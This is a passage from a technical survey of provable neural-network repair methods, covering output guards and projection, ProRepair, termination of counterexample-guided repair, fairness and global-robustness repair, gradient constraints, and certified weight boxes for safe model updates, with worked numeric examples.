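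Clamping is usually the better choice when the same bounds apply to every input the network will receive. Its main drawback is that all outputs beyond a bound become equal to that bound. This matters if another program ranks inputs by their outputs or needs to know how the output changes with the input.

Bounds that apply in only one region need more care. Suppose the two-unit network's output must also be at least 2 for x in [3, 4], as it is now. Clamping every output to [0, 1.5] would break this second property. A guard can first check whether the input is in the box, which takes two comparisons per coordinate, and clamp only if it is. But the output then jumps from 1.5 to 2 as x passes 2, which could be a problem in a controller. An edited ReLU network stays continuous. (REASSURE's patches are in effect guards that fade out smoothly at the edge of each region.)

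A guard also corrects nothing outside its box. In the foggy-image experiment, a guard that returned the right label inside each of the fifty boxes would have satisfied all fifty properties and left every other prediction unchanged. PREPARED's edit lowered accuracy on other images, but it also corrected most of the corrupted variants, which a guard would not have done. The reason to edit the weights in that experiment is therefore generalisation, since a guard could have provided the guarantee with almost no effort.

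Clamping each output separately can't enforce a property that relates several outputs, such as y₁ ≤ y₂. The equivalent correction is projection, which replaces the outputs with the nearest point that satisfies the property. For y₁ ≤ y₂, projection simply sets both outputs to their average whenever y₁ is larger. For a general polytope, the program has to solve a small optimisation problem every time the network runs, which may be too slow for real-time use.

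Projection is particularly simple for linear equations because it is a fixed affine map. Conservation of mass and zero flow through the boundary are both linear equations in the velocities, so one extra layer with constant weights could have enforced them in the mantle-flow network for every input, up to rounding. If the true flow satisfies both equations, projecting a prediction never increases its squared error, whereas PREPARED's edit made the predictions less accurate. Tao and Thakur did not compare it with a projection layer, which would have been a stronger baseline than the penalties they tested.

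Guards can handle some either-or rules better than editing does. For example, if "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, a guard can raise that score just above the next lowest whenever the rule fails. Different inputs may satisfy different alternatives, whereas editing with the mixed-integer program requires one alternative to hold over the whole region.

### ProRepair: move the features to a safe place

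PREPARED's TinyImageNet edit suggested that the last layer may be the wrong one to change if the aim is to correct similar inputs too. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ProRepair, a method that changes the early layers and keeps the later ones fixed.

The early layers turn an input into a list of numbers called features, and the later layers turn the features into scores. Each label has a set of features that the later layers assign to it. Editing the later layers moves these sets, which can affect every input. ProRepair leaves the sets in place and moves the features of the faulty inputs into the set for the correct label.

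For a single faulty input, the method first searches for a small box of features that is provably safe. Suppose there is one feature, h, and the later layers compute 2h − 3, which must be at least 0. The faulty input has h = 1. With a radius of 0.1, the first box is [0.9, 1.1], where the output can be as low as −1.2. The method moves the centre to the point in the box with the highest output, 1.1, and checks again. After six moves the centre is 1.6 and the box is [1.5, 1.7], where the output is never below 0. In a real network the later layers are not linear, so the method uses the bounding tool auto_LiRPA to choose the direction of each move and to prove that the final box is safe.

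The second step trains the early layers by gradient descent until the input's feature is within 0.1 of 1.6, the centre of the box. The target is the centre because the distance to the box falls to zero at its edge, so gradient descent on that distance could stall just outside.

To repair a whole input region, ProRepair repeats the following steps:

1. Bound the network's outputs over the region with linear functions of the input, and use these to pick the input that looks worst.
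2. If that input really violates the property, correct it as above.
3. Bound the outputs again. If the bounds prove the property, the region is finished.
4. Otherwise cut the region in half and treat each half as a new property.

The method scores each coordinate by multiplying its width by the size of its coefficients in the linear bounds that fail, then halves the coordinate with the highest score. In the earlier example with the bound y ≥ 0.16 − 0.14x₁, x₁ ranges over [0, 8] and scores 1.12, while x₂ scores 0. On the ACAS Xu networks, all 36 repairs succeeded with this rule, taking 150 steps on average. When the method halved the widest coordinate instead, 34 succeeded and the average was 357.7 steps.

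ProRepair returns a network only when it has proved the required property on every piece of the region, so the guarantee covers the entire region. It stops without a result if the number of pieces exceeds a set limit of 10,000.

In the ACAS Xu test, each of 36 networks violated one safety property, probably the aircraft rule whose violations Katz and colleagues later judged acceptable. ProRepair repaired all 36, each in 21 seconds or less, and ended with the input region cut into between 22 and 445 pieces. APRNN repaired eight, although it started with the region cut into more than 500 pieces. Nobody could measure the repaired networks' accuracy because the ACAS Xu training and test data are not public.

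Other tests did measure accuracy. One involved correcting 50 images that contained a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes the network give a wrong label. For a CIFAR10 classifier with one kind of trigger, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.76% with ProRepair and to 42.57% with APRNN. ProRepair also corrected 74.3% of other images with the same trigger, compared with 23.9% for APRNN. These repairs apply to individual images, so they don't guarantee behaviour over a region.

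ProRepair works when far more coordinates vary than APRNN can handle, because it doesn't list the region's corners. On CIFAR10, it completed 50 of 50 repairs when 20 coordinates could vary and 41 of 50 when 160 could. It completed 49 of 50 when all 784 pixels of a digit image could vary by 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. ProRepair is limited by its verifier. If the verifier's bounds are too loose, ProRepair keeps cutting the region into smaller pieces without ever obtaining a proof.

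There was no comparison with PREPARED, although it had appeared the year before. PREPARED also solved every ACAS Xu problem Tao and Thakur tested, and its image edits covered fifty boxes at once with all 3,072 pixel values free to vary. The two methods were tested on different networks and regions, so these figures don't show which is better.

ProRepair can change all the weights in several layers, and it computes bounds only for networks whose weights are already known, so it can use much tighter bounds than the linear program. This should help when interval bounds force too large an edit. But its objective is the distance between features, not the size of the change to the weights, and its running time depends on how many rounds it needs.

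### When does repairing counterexamples end?

ProRepair belongs to a family of methods that alternate between finding violations and removing them. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) examines whether this loop is certain to end.

Counterexample-guided methods treat repair as an optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints, one for each input in the region. Each round solves an easier problem with constraints only for the counterexamples found so far. A verifier then checks the result and either accepts it or adds another counterexample.

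If each round finds the smallest edit that corrects all the known counterexamples, the first edit that the verifier accepts is the smallest valid one. Every valid edit has to correct those same counterexamples, so none can be smaller.

On the two-unit network with the target [0, 1.5], the worst violation is at x = 2, where the output is 2. The smallest correction lowers w₁ by 0.25, so the network computes 0.75x. The verifier accepts this correction, and the loop ends after one round. This is the smallest edit that keeps the output within the target, and the linear program cannot find it.

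This outcome depends on which counterexample the verifier returns. An optimal verifier returns the worst one. An early-exit verifier returns the first one it finds, which might be x = 1.6. The smallest correction makes the output at 1.6 exactly 1.5, and every input above 1.6 still violates the bound. The next counterexamples might be 1.7, 1.75, 1.775 and so on, with each step half as long as the last. They approach 1.8 but never reach it, so the loop runs forever even though a valid edit exists.

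Boetius and colleagues obtained the following results.

| Model | Property | Verifier | Certain to end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression model, linear classifier or single ReLU unit | Linear | Optimal | Yes, under mild assumptions |
| Neural network | Bounded input region | Optimal | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded input region | Optimal | No |
| Any of these | Any of these | Early-exit | No |

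The bounded case is unresolved, and it matters most for interval editing because a box is a bounded region. Practical properties rarely allow an input to grow without limit, as an unbounded region would.

Every repair loop in the experiments ended, despite the negative result for early-exit verifiers. On ACAS Xu and a digit classifier, the early-exit verifier consistently led to faster repairs. The optimal verifier often needed fewer rounds, but finding the worst counterexample usually took more time than the fewer rounds saved. Fast search tools that cannot prove anything also sped up the loop, provided a verifier made the final check.

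For a network with several layers, the smallest correction in each round is hard to find, as the exact solvers from 2020 showed. Practical loops therefore use gradient descent or another approximation, which doesn't guarantee that the final edit is the smallest. PREPARED's linear program doesn't guarantee this either, but it is certain to finish.

### Properties that compare two inputs

An output bound applies to one input at a time. Fairness and some kinds of robustness depend on how the outputs for two inputs compare, so neither a clamp nor a fixed interval expresses them directly.

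ProF repairs networks for individual fairness, which requires the same decision for people who differ only in protected attributes. A broader version also requires this when other attributes differ slightly. Suppose the earlier network with y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂ approves people when y is positive, x₁ is the protected attribute, and x₂ may vary by 1. A person at (4, 0) gets 0.2 and is approved, but a similar person at (8, 1) gets −0.6 and is refused.

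ProF forms a region of all similar people around each person in a chosen list. It requires the output interval over each region to lie either entirely at or above zero or entirely below it. It needs a mixed-integer program because of this either-or choice.

ProF trains the earlier layers to narrow their intervals, and a second term in the loss helps keep the network accurate on a small set of training examples. If every interval shrank to a single point, similar people would have identical features and therefore identical decisions. Training does not guarantee this, so ProF also changes the last layer. The simplest version of that step uses the same four inequalities per weight as PREPARED, and the full version uses the tighter linear bounds.

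Ma and colleagues report that, across four data sets, ProF removed an average of 95.93% of the unfairness over the full data and 93.16% over the entire input space. The best earlier method removed 71.44% and 72.67%. These percentages were measured, and the proof covers only the regions around the listed people.

A simple way to meet the strict definition, again without changing the weights, is to give the network the same fixed age and gender for everyone, so that its decision cannot depend on them. This may reduce accuracy, and it does nothing about other attributes correlated with age or gender, but ProF's definition doesn't cover those either. The looser definition is harder to meet, because small differences in income or other unprotected attributes can still change the decision.

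Global robustness, a related property, requires that the output change by at most ε whenever an input anywhere in a region moves by an allowed amount. *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repairs networks that violate it.

Their method searches for one steep point instead of a pair of inputs, because if the output changes by more than 0.5 while the input moves by 0.1, the slope must exceed 5 somewhere in between. In a ReLU network the slope is constant within each linear region, so a mixed-integer solver can look for the steepest regions one at a time.

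REGLO then finds the smallest edit to the last layer's weights that keeps the output change in those regions within ε. This problem is convex, and for two common measures of the edit's size it is a linear program. It always has a solution, since a constant output satisfies the bound. A correction can make other regions steeper, so REGLO repeats the search and correction. For ReLU networks, Fu and colleagues prove that the process ends and that the final network satisfies the property everywhere.

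That proof requires finding every steep region, which is realistic only for small networks. On three security tasks with 7, 15 and 25 input features, REGLO took between 3 seconds and under 9 minutes to produce networks that satisfied the property. A training method with the same goal took more than two hours on two of the tasks and had not finished the third after 24 hours.

On two larger tests, Fu and colleagues sampled inputs at random and repaired 30 of the areas they found. One network predicted credit risk, and its output was allowed to change by at most 0.01 when only the applicant's age changed. The repair lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 75.6% and the proven limit on the change from 12.5 to 0.29, which is still 29 times the allowed maximum. An attack found a change of 0.028 in the repaired network, so the network still broke the 0.01 requirement, even though the reported share of sampled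 pairs that broke it was 0.0%.

For a traffic sign classifier, the allowed change was 0.5. After the repair for one class of sign, the largest change an attack found was 0.2, but the proven limit was 7.6, so it is unknown whether the repaired network satisfies the property.

### Constraints on the gradient

The same link between slopes and output changes is one reason to constrain a network's gradient directly. Tao and Thakur's 2025 method, ProGrad, does this, but only at individual inputs.

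The gradient of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices, with the units that are off left out. If the on/off pattern is fixed and only one layer's weights can change, every entry of the gradient is linear in the unknown weights. At x = 1.5, for example, both units of the two-unit network are on, so the slope is w₁ − w₂, which is now 1. To reduce it to at most 0.5, the linear program needs

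w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0.5, 1.5w₁ + b₁ > 0 and 1.5w₂ + b₂ > 0.

The last two conditions keep both units on. The smallest solution changes one weight by 0.5.

Most of the tests concern explanations of a network's decisions. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the actual one, and gives each word in a sentence a share of the credit for the output. Tao and Thakur took sentences whose sentiment small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models had misclassified, and required each word's share in the small model to be within 0.05 of its share in a larger model that had classified the sentence correctly.

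For 100 sentences, the original Llama model met 25.45% of these constraints. Fine-tuning raised this to 52.67% but lowered the model's accuracy from 60.55% to 49.08%. ProGrad met all the constraints, with an accuracy of 60.67%. It also met them all for the Qwen model, whose accuracy rose from 85.89% to 88.19%.

None of this guarantees anything about a sentence that is not on the list. In a ReLU network, a constraint on the gradient at one input also holds throughout that input's linear region, because the gradient is constant there, but that region may be tiny. A bound on the gradient over a whole box would be more useful, because a finite set of tests could then bound the outputs across the box. Tao and Thakur suggest adapting PREPARED to gradient constraints over polytopes as future work.

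### Certifying the weights before an update

All the methods so far produce one network, and further training invalidates the proof. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) first proves that a whole set of weights is acceptable, then allows any update that stays within that set.

The set of allowed parameters is a box around the current values, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. Suppose a network computes wx and its output must lie in [0, 1.5] for x in [1, 2]. Every w between 0 and 0.75 satisfies this. If later training produces w = 0.9, the system sets w to 0.75, which clamps the weights instead of the outputs. The guarantee holds for any training data and algorithm because it depends only on the final weights.

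For a larger network, the method uses interval bound propagation with intervals on the weights instead of the inputs. Gradient-based optimisation widens these intervals while keeping the computed performance above a required level. Bounding the outputs for one set of weight intervals takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

They certify average performance on an earlier task, such as accuracy, which is a weaker property than an output bound over a region. They estimate this average from a finite sample, so the proof has to allow for sampling error. With 10,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, their formula gives an allowance of about 1.2 percentage points, so certifying an error of at most 10% requires a computed worst case of at most 8.8%. Even then, an update could spoil the output for a particular input as long as the average stays high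 enough.

A large box may not be useful, because the optimisation tends to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output while keeping the important weights almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes along the way and choose among them later. Using a sample of data from the next task helps much more. In one test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task rose from 20% with an ordinary box to 73% when they used such a sample to decide which 82.5% of the weights to freeze.

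Because interval errors grow from layer to layer, the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change. In the tests with large pretrained language models, the certified part was a single linear layer applied to the model's output.

The same idea could protect a provable interval edit against later training, if the proof covered a box of inputs and a box of weights together. Interval arithmetic can handle both, though the bounds would be even looser. The edit would also need to leave room for the weights to change. In the network that computes wx, the smallest edit from w = 1 gives w = 0.75, the top of the permitted range, so later training could lower the weight but not raise it. Editing for the narrower target [0, 1.3] gives w = 0.65, which allows an increase of 0.1.
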